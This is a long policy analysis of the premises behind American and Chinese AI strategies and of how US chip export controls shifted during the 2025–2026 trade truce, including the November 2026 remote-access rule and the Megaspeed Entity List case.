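Some controls grew in the 1990s, usually where a new danger had replaced the old one. From 1990 the Commerce Department could require a licence by telling an exporter that a product might help a foreign weapons programme. The scandals of 1997 led Congress to tighten computer export rules that the administration had loosened only two years earlier, although there had been no war or break in relations with Russia or China.

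How far relations had changed also affected the controls. Détente with Moscow in the 1970s led to thousands of exceptions, but CoCom kept its lists and the veto. After the invasion of Afghanistan, its members stopped proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union. They gave up the veto only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

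## What American and Chinese AI strategies assume about each other

In the 1990s the United States raised its limits on computer exports as computers improved, so Russia and China could legally buy machines some years behind the best. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach for advanced chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described it as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

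The change removed a natural end point. Under a sliding scale, officials can release a chip once American industry has moved two generations beyond it, so the controls loosen as technology advances. The new policy sought the largest possible lead, so no given lead was large enough to serve as what Dewar calls a signpost for relaxing the controls.

### Four premises in American strategy

Sullivan was building on premises that an official commission had already written down. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in 2021, contains four premises that run through later American strategy:

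| Premise | The commission's version | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| China seeks to dominate AI | China is determined to surpass the United States and could do so within a decade | Chinese intent |
| Civilian AI serves the military | AI is the "quintessential" dual-use technology, and competitors are developing it for military use | Chinese capability and intent |
| A lead can be kept | The United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips | Technology and American effort |
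| A lead is decisive | Advances in AI build on themselves and favour whoever moves first | Technology |

Better relations could change what Americans believe about China's ambitions or its army, but they would not change the belief that a decisive lead in AI is possible, which officials could hold whoever governed in Beijing. Even a friendly China might want to lead in AI, as Japan, an American ally, wanted to lead in computers in the 1980s.

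Later statements often went further than the commission's. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) said that "countries of concern" were already using AI, some of it American, for purposes such as weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance.

In May 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, wrote that Beijing was spreading AI through Chinese society "all with the aim of strengthening its military prowess and economic potency". FDD (2025) counted China's promotion of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as part of this effort. Two months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommended that the government support open American models, partly for their "geostrategic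 value". Since both governments encourage open models, China's promotion of them is weak evidence of hostile intent.

### Softer language about China

The *Action Plan*, written under President Trump, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, observed that the administration had moved from mainly restricting chips to promoting American AI abroad. But Trump's officials still treated leadership as the goal (CNAS, 2025), and the plan called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

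The description of China itself softened a few months later. CNAS (2022) had found an "overwhelming focus on China" in Biden's National Security Strategy. The Asia chapter of the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) aims to win the economic future and prevent military confrontation, and it looks forward to a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing". When discussing military danger, it often refers to "any competitor" or "a potentially hostile power" without naming China. The German broadcaster DW's *What does Trump's new US security strategy mean for Asia?* (2025) noted that the strategy doesn't emphasise democratic values in Asia either. The Pentagon's 2022 National Defense Strategy had called China the "pacing challenge". In the January 2026 edition, the Pentagon ranked defending the American homeland ahead of deterring China and said it did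 not want to dominate or humiliate the country.

The premises about technology did not soften. The White House listed AI among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power" and promised to preserve the American advantage in them. In September 2026 Trump was still saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The same strategy also blames four administrations for believing that trade and investment would draw China into a "rules-based international order" long after events had disproved it. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a friendly assumption can outlive the facts as easily as a hostile one.

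### What Beijing assumes

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan argued that the leading developed countries were already using AI to strengthen their economies and protect their security. It also acknowledged that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips.

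The plan has a section on applying military-civil fusion to AI. This policy calls for companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to run it. The American premise about civilian AI therefore rests on published Chinese policy, although the policy does not show how much sharing happens. Chinese officials have since used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public and have spoken of "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", which may be only a change of label.

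American strategists also wanted closer ties between industry and government. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* denied proposing "China-style" fusion, but asked for a government-led process to rebalance the roles of government, industry and universities. The two approaches do differ, because American companies have much more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse military work. In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested.

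Beijing also assumes that foreigners may cut off its supplies. This happened in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and Trump had to intervene to save it. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China must become self-reliant in AI and master high-end chips and basic software.

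The softer wording of the December 2025 US National Security Strategy did not persuade Chinese strategists. Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 US National Security Strategy* reports that they broadly cautioned against reading its emphasis on the Western Hemisphere as an overall easing of pressure on China. Their caution is reasonable, because a government that still wanted to hold China back could easily publish the same sentences, which makes them weak evidence of a change in intent.

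### What "security" means in official texts

Some apparent hostility may be a matter of vocabulary. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act and a 2023 order by President Biden. A computer moved a window 15 words wide along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. The authors then scored each pair:

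score = ln[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. Two words score 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

| Texts | Words most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
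| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials treat it as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials treat it as something to keep from disturbing social order.

Their American result is fragile. If the window moves one word at a time, each word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appeared in exactly 15, so it probably occurred only once in the American sample, close to "safety". The Chinese result is stronger. By the same calculation, "stability" occurred nine times, nearly always near *anquan*.

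Guo and Zhang also argue that the three governments are not competing over a single asset, because they are regulating different things. But two governments can regulate chatbots for different reasons and still want the same chips. The texts they studied are mostly about governing AI, and defence strategies would be a better place to look for assumptions about an adversary. The study's narrower, practical lesson is that an American who reads a Chinese call for AI "security" as a statement about rivalry may be looking at a rule about public order.

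### Each side's measures as the other's evidence

The two governments have used each other's policies to justify their own. When BIS announced its chip controls in October 2022, a senior Commerce official justified them partly by citing China's aim, set out in its 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. Five months later Xi spoke of containment. In May 2024 China set up a third state fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). On 2 December 2024 BIS tightened the controls again, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. A year later the White House listed threats to American mineral supplies among the Chinese practices it wanted to end.

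Each side's response is poor evidence of its motives. China would have built its own chip industry after the October 2022 export controls whether it sought military dominance or only feared losing its supply. Both motives make that response about equally likely, so an American analyst who thought China hostile in 2022 should not have become much more certain because of the state fund.

Chinese analysts face the same problem in interpreting the American controls. The October 2022 rule is consistent with wanting only to keep chips from the Chinese army, but also with wanting to slow the whole Chinese economy. Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead fits the broader motive better. In the same speech he praised the technology restrictions on Russia as a way to impose costs on an adversary and degrade its forces over time, which a reader in Beijing could fairly count as evidence of that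 broader motive.

Some of the suspicion predates this exchange. China set its 2030 target before there were any chip controls to react to, and the United States has refused to sell China weapons since 1989.

### From premises to chip rules

Washington had begun restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China by 2019, according to CNAS (2025). BIS also added the telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, and in October it added AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii for their part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

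The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, anywhere in China, usually with a presumption of denial for the chips. BIS measures a chip's processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, well above the limit of 4,800.

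At first the rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the same processing power but slower links. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought these chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, to stop resale, and to companies from Country Group D:5 and Macau wherever they are located. In December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

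The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended chip export limits beyond adversaries. It gave 18 close partners nearly free access, capped the computing power that most other countries could import, and kept an effective ban on China. Capping sales to friendly countries makes sense only to officials who believe that a lead in AI is very valuable and that chips are easily diverted.

The premise about China's military shaped the rules most directly. In 1995 the Clinton administration let civilian buyers in China purchase computers three and a half times as fast as those it allowed military buyers. The 2022 rule applied one limit to both. If officials believe that anything a Chinese company learns will reach the army, a separate limit for civilians is pointless. If they stopped believing this, they could restore the 1995 distinction, but buyers can easily misstate their purpose, as the supercomputers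 that reached a Russian weapons laboratory show.

The premise that the United States needs the largest possible lead affected its export limits. BIS kept the chip performance limit at 4,800 from October 2023 to January 2025 while the best chips improved rapidly, so the gap between the chips available to American and Chinese buyers widened without another rule.

### Who can undo each part

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence act. Unlike earlier export laws, the 2018 act has no expiry date. Its statement of policy names no country, but commits the United States to maintaining leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The assumption that the United States leads is therefore part of permanent law, while China is targeted almost entirely through regulations.

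| Measure | Who can end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, countries covered and licence review policy | BIS, by publishing a new rule | Continues |
| Ordinary Entity List entry | A committee of officials from several departments, by unanimous vote | Continues |
| Huawei's Entity List entry | The same committee, after the Commerce Secretary certifies to Congress that Huawei has met set conditions | Continues |
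| 2023 order limiting American investment in Chinese AI | The president, although Congress wrote a similar programme into law in December 2025 | Its national emergency ends after a year |
| Export Control Reform Act | Congress and the president, by passing a new law | Continues |

BIS can change its rules quickly because the 2018 act exempts it from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. Since BIS answers to the president through the Commerce Secretary, a president could end the chip controls without a vote in Congress. Legally, the controls are closer to the Syria sanctions that Trump revoked in 2025 than to the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

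It is easier to add an organisation to the Entity List than to remove one. The committee that decides, drawn mainly from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list after the others have changed their minds, much as a single CoCom member could keep an outdated item under export control.

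Congress could also make the chip rules harder to undo by writing them into statute. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews several bills meant to close gaps in the controls, including the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. A president can ease a BIS rule in a day, but easing a control that Congress has enacted may take another act, as it did for Russia, which remained under Jackson–Vanik for 21 years.

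### The premises beside the evidence

China's government has published its goal of leading in AI, but it is less clear what kind of lead it wants. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for how widely people and companies should use AI, with rates above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for new devices and AI agents. China could meet these targets without owning the most capable model.

There is less public evidence on military use. AI has military uses in any country, and China has a policy of exploiting them. But a licensing officer has to judge how much the Chinese army would gain from one more shipment of civilian chips, which is a separate question.

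Whether the United States can keep a lead depends on what one measures. The American advantage in chips is large. David Feith, a former State Department official, told a Senate committee in June that the supply of AI computing power was likely to be decisive. Feith (2026) said that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and were falling further behind, partly because of export controls.

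The gap between the models has looked much narrower. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Comparisons of released models can understate a country's lead if its companies have stronger models they haven't released. The House Select Committee on the CCP still describes Chinese models as lagging, and attributes the lag to China's weakness in chipmaking equipment.

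Chinese models can be close to American ones despite a wide gap in chips for several reasons. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. The committee found that China legally buys large numbers of advanced AI chips and gets around the controls by renting computing power abroad. A shortage of chips may also take time to affect the quality of models. The committee blames gaps in the rules and their enforcement, while Abiri thinks that software spreads too fast for any lead to last. Those explanations point to opposite policies, and a few more years of data on models and chips would help distinguish between them.

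Current gaps between American and Chinese AI cannot confirm that a lead will be decisive, because that is a claim about the future. The strongest form of the claim is the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). In this view, AI systems will eventually do most AI research. The country ahead at that point will improve its systems faster than anyone else, turn them into new weapons, and become able to disarm its rivals easily. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can keep its own systems under control.

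Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on speed. Suppose that two countries follow the same path and one is three months behind. The leader's systems are then better by this factor:

advantage = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If AI capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead gives a 1.4-fold advantage, which would seldom decide a war. If AI research is automated and capability doubles every month, the same lead gives an eightfold advantage. If capability doubles every week, the advantage exceeds 8,000-fold. People who agree on how many months a rival is behind can therefore disagree about whether the gap matters.

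Critics doubt that even a large lead in AI would let a country disarm a nuclear power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead.

### Whether there is a race

Rendall and his co-authors describe the AI race as a story that took hold in the United States. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans at most tasks. They write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They fear that an American sprint could provoke the race that Americans assume is already under way, and that both countries would then neglect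 safety and might lose control of the technology.

Abiri adds that companies and politicians benefit from the story because they use it to argue against regulation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". This fits the earlier account of threat inflation, in which a warning spreads because it serves the people who repeat it. But Abiri finds officials and companies using the argument in China too, and a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false.

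People who think the contest is real respond that a government's present plans offer little protection. Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, told senators in December 2025 that the United States led at the frontier and could keep its lead only with enough energy, talent and, above all, chips. He described a race at the frontier that might determine American military and economic leadership (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a stake in the answer. His argument still has force, because Beijing could decide to race later and would then start from whatever position American policy had left it in. Chinese companies also have more ambitious goals than the State Council's targets. Amadori and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba has called artificial general intelligence his company's main objective.

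Part of the disagreement is about what "race" means. In the *Action Plan*, the White House expects the winner to be whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", which makes the race a contest for customers and technical standards. China is clearly competing in that contest, but Rendall et al. deny that the Chinese state is leading a drive to build superintelligence first. Evidence of commercial competition, such as free Chinese models, does little to show that such a drive exists. Better evidence would be a decision by Beijing to take scarce chips away from its many competing companies and give them to one national project.

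If the American story does push China into a race, later Chinese behaviour will seem to prove that the story was right all along. Documents from before the chip controls are therefore especially useful. The 2017 plan contains evidence for both camps. It called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, but most of it covers industry, public services and running cities.

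## Which AI controls moved when US–China relations warmed in 2025 and 2026

The trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in South Korea on 30 October 2025 was a mild test of the assumptions behind American chip controls. If the controls depended on relations between the two governments, they should have loosened. Some did, but in November 2026 Washington issued a rule that *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, ranks as the administration's biggest move on technology controls since Trump returned to office.

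### Whether the relationship changed or only the tone

The truce paused a dispute in which each country threatened the other's supplies. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts that China introduced export controls on some rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, in April 2025 and greatly widened them in October. Between those two steps, BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. After the leaders met, each government suspended its latest measure for a year.

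Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi visited the White House in September, and they arranged to meet again in Shenzhen in November. Their officials held an eighth round of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). On 9 November, as the year-long suspension was expiring, the two governments extended the truce by two months. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) linked the extension to the coming summit.

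Trump's tone towards China softened around the Beijing visit. He welcomed Chinese students, supported China-linked purchases of American farmland and played down espionage as something both countries do. He had also suggested letting Chinese carmakers into the American market. In *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?*, Seth (2026) contrasted these remarks with the tariffs and export curbs that Trump's government was still pursuing.

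Much less changed in the areas that lead each country to plan against the other. The United States still refused to sell China its best AI chips. Beijing suspended its ban on selling certain minerals to American buyers in general but kept its ban on sending dual-use goods to the American military. The truce brought China lower tariffs and a chance to buy better chips, so a Chinese government that still meant to overtake the United States in AI would probably have accepted it too. The truce is therefore weak evidence about Chinese intentions, and nothing suggests that Chinese capabilities shrank.

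The thaw can show which controls respond when a president wants better relations, but not whether they would remain if China were no longer hostile. It also includes no event comparable to the fall of Assad from which to measure a lag.

### What changed, and who changed it

| Date | Measure | Direction | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter | Commerce Department |
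| May 2025 | End of plans to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser, mainly for other countries | BIS |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license some H20 sales | Looser | Trump administration |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter | BIS |
| 10 November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | Looser | BIS, under the truce |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200 chips | Looser | BIS, after an announcement by Trump |
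| 7 April 2026 | Later deadline for some chip designers | Slightly looser | BIS |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies abroad | Unchanged | BIS |
| 9 November 2026 | Affiliates Rule suspension extended by two months | Unchanged | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Tighter | Treasury and National Security Council, through BIS |
| 25 November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other companies join the Entity List | Tighter | Committee of several departments |

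Four of these steps came before the truce, so the truce did not cause them. The government published little about the two H20 decisions. It told Nvidia privately that it needed a licence, and three months later that it would grant some licences, so the public learned of both decisions from the company. The H20 was a weak chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, notes that the government approved exports only in limited quantities. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from allies and industry, but the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

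The truce led directly to the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) took effect 11 days after the leaders met. A year later, the bureau extended the suspension by two months instead of revoking the rule.

The H200 decision loosened controls the most. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip and that the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, replacing a presumption of denial. The rule, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January.

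An exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers and that the buyer will screen its own users. A US laboratory must test every shipment. According to the Federal Register, the applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and Huawei had no plans to match it before the end of 2027. The institute estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips that Chinese factories could produce in 2026. Actual shipments could be lower, because BIS can refuse applications and Beijing has been trying to do without American chips.

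Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision to release the H200 by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Nvidia already had a newer generation of chips, so the decision partly restored the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022. Officials still seeking the largest possible lead would have had no reason to release the H200 just because a better chip existed.

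The spring changes were smaller. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave some chip designers until the end of the year to apply for approved status. On 31 May, in the same month as the Beijing summit, the bureau reminded exporters in guidance that the 2023 licence requirement for companies from D:5 countries and Macau still applied (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026; summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*).

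BIS made all these changes without a vote in Congress, usually within weeks of a political decision. While relations warmed, the United States kept China in Country Group D:5 and Huawei on the Entity List, and did not offer to license Nvidia's best chips for sale in China.

### What Congress did during the thaw

Most members of Congress wanted tighter controls. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control chip rentals as well as exports. Its sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, argued that existing controls let China get American technology "through the cloud". The bill had not become law when the administration issued its own rule ten months later.

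That same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. Senate proposals would make the Commerce Department track where chips end up, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

These margins are about as wide as the one by which the House created its China committee in 2023, so the truce, then less than three months old, had not obviously weakened support for controls. The votes had some effect even though the measures did not become law. The Institute for Progress links the H200 rule to "America First" proposals to serve American customers before Chinese ones, and the rule's condition about American supply does roughly that.

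### What the November rule requires

A Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting therefore remained a legal way around the US restrictions on AI chips for China for four years after they began in October 2022.

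The rule of 19 November 2026 required a licence for that route when a data centre provided "significant" computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total score of 12 million on the BIS measure of processing power. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, far fewer than the many thousands developers use to train leading models.

Data centres that operate as one network count together. If a Malaysian company rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer, the score is 7.9 million and nobody needs a licence. If it then rents the developer 300 more at a second, linked site, the total reaches 12.6 million and the licence requirement applies.

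The requirement also applies after the first sale. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it switches them to Chinese clients above the threshold, even if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Data centres that were already serving such clients have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

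The second part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS can add more countries, and it warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. None of the five countries is an American adversary, but the assumption about China has spread to them because their data centres have Chinese customers.

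The third part covers chips that designers order from foreign factories. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is meant for data centres, and therefore needs a licence, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Manufacturers now have fewer ways to do so when the designer is from a restricted country.

BIS will judge applications to serve Chinese clients case by case, which is milder than its policy on sales. It normally refuses to let a Chinese company buy chips better than the H200, but it will consider letting the same company rent them in Malaysia. The government keeps most licensing decisions confidential, so outsiders may take a long time to learn how strict the rule is.

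The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, and credited it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was finishing it. The Treasury and the National Security Council may have taken over a Commerce draft, or the departments may have been competing for credit.

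### The Megaspeed affair

The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead.

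The company stayed off the Entity List for another 17 months. According to Rhodium Group, press reports in November 2026 alleged that Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and had delayed a listing that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for acting late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

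On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had happened.

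### Why the United States tightened during a thaw

There are at least six possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Institutional inertia | Old controls stay in place and officials write few new ones |
| A continuing military threat | Controls stay tight whatever the leaders say |
| New evidence of diversion | New controls aim at the routes, soon after officials learn of them |
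| Bargaining | Controls tighten before talks, and governments then trade them away |
| Election politics | The timing follows votes or the prospect of investigations |
| Fear of AI that speeds its own development | Limits on large amounts of computing power for Chinese developers |

Inertia could explain the controls that nobody changed and the May guidance, which repeated a 2023 requirement. David Meale, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that Trump's warmth would run up against a "deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk". But inertia does not explain the November rule on renting chips, which narrowed a position on cloud computing that BIS had held since 2009. People outside the agency pushed the rule through while the department responsible hesitated.

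The military explanation has the most support in the official text, which cites weapons and cyber-attacks. On this view, there was no reason to loosen controls, because China's army did not become weaker or friendlier during the thaw. This explains why controls exist, but it does not explain well why the same agency opened the way for powerful chips to enter China itself in January 2026, or why November was the moment to act. Officials may have judged that the H200 had become safe to sell under conditions, but then the danger depends more on the chip and the customer than on a fixed view of the adversary.

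Diversion explains much of what the November measures cover. Four of the five added countries are in Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed and its affiliates operated, and the new listings include companies in three of them. American buyers there are exempt. But the largest part of the rule deals with renting, which was legal and required no smuggling. The evidence was also older than it looked, because Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The administration had been slow to act on what its own agents knew, but it acted within weeks after the allegation that Commerce had held up a listing became public in November 2026.

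Bargaining explains the loosening better than it explains the November rule. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for a Chinese suspension, and Trump attached a price to the H200. A president can also use controls as signals, much as Nixon eased the embargo on China before his visit. Trump's remark about Lutnick suggests that the wish to protect the truce delayed the Megaspeed listing too. If the administration had wanted the November rule as a bargaining chip for Shenzhen, it could have threatened the rule or published it as a proposal, but it put the rule into force at once, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Still, case-by-case review gives Trump something to offer later. If the administration suspends the rule in return for a Chinese concession in the coming months, the bargaining explanation will look much stronger.

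The rule came 13 days after the 3 November elections, so it could not have won Republicans any votes. But Democrats won both houses of Congress and will be able to investigate the administration and Nvidia from January. Morrison Foerster cites predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the rule's background, and The Information thought the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Lind and Mastanduno described the same pattern in the Cold War, when officials found it safer to control too much after an embarrassing sale. The timing is therefore consistent with election politics, although a bill that received 369 votes in the House shows that demand for such a rule began before the scandal.

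The last explanation concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum, from using AI to write code, which laboratories have long done, to models that build their successors without people, which are not yet possible but may be close. If reaching that point gives the leader a decisive advantage, as Anthropic and many supporters of controls argue, the United States has a short time in which its lead in computing power matters most. Anthropic also wants to limit the speed of frontier development, but thinks the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down as well. Huang and others see self-improvement as ordinary progress, and argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance.

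The November rule fits the first view in that it limits large blocks of computing power and exempts recommender systems, which do not help build better models. But BIS does not mention self-improvement in its opening justification, and the administration left the H200 policy in place. Officials who expected the race to be decided within months would be unlikely to close a data centre in Malaysia to Chinese developers while still considering applications to ship chips to Shanghai.

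No single explanation covers both January and November. The belief that Chinese access to computing power is dangerous was widespread and did not depend on the truce, and the legal rental route gave its supporters an obvious target. The scandal and the election then weakened the people in the administration who preferred to wait. On this reading, the controls moved because a different group of officials got to decide, and relations with Beijing affected the controls mainly by slowing them down. The evidence for this reading is only a few weeks old, and some of it comes from rival departments blaming each other.

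### What looser and tighter controls would do to the gap

Rhodium Group compared two directions Trump could take. It divided the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent or smuggle.

In the first scenario Trump treats the controls as something to trade, and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. The American advantage peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then falls. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. That doubles the 2027 advantage from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China can make its own chips:

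| American advantage in 2030 | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement more than triples the United States' advantage if Chinese chipmaking struggles, and increases it by much less if Chinese chipmaking succeeds.

Reading down the columns assumes that American policy has no effect on Chinese factories, which Huang's side disputes. If they are right and strict controls turn slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the choice is between the top left and bottom right of the table, and both give 5 to 1. The hawks' policy can work by 2030 only if controls do not speed up Chinese production very much. China was already pursuing self-reliance before the November rule, which gives the hawks some support, because a country already trying as hard as it can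 cannot try much harder.

Rhodium Group argues that in both scenarios the United States has to close the smuggling and rental routes first, because otherwise it can neither enforce a ban nor charge for access. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

### China's extension of its own pause

China did not retaliate at the first opportunity. It had suspended a 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite, until 27 November 2026, and could have restored the ban by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, on 24 November, eight days after the remote-access rule and one day after the Megaspeed filing, its Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures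 on dual-use items export* (2026) reported.

China had made similar choices before the rule. On 9 November it extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that, on the same day, China also extended by two months its suspension of an April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to American organisations. The ministry granted the same extension to 11 companies on its separate list of "unreliable" entities.

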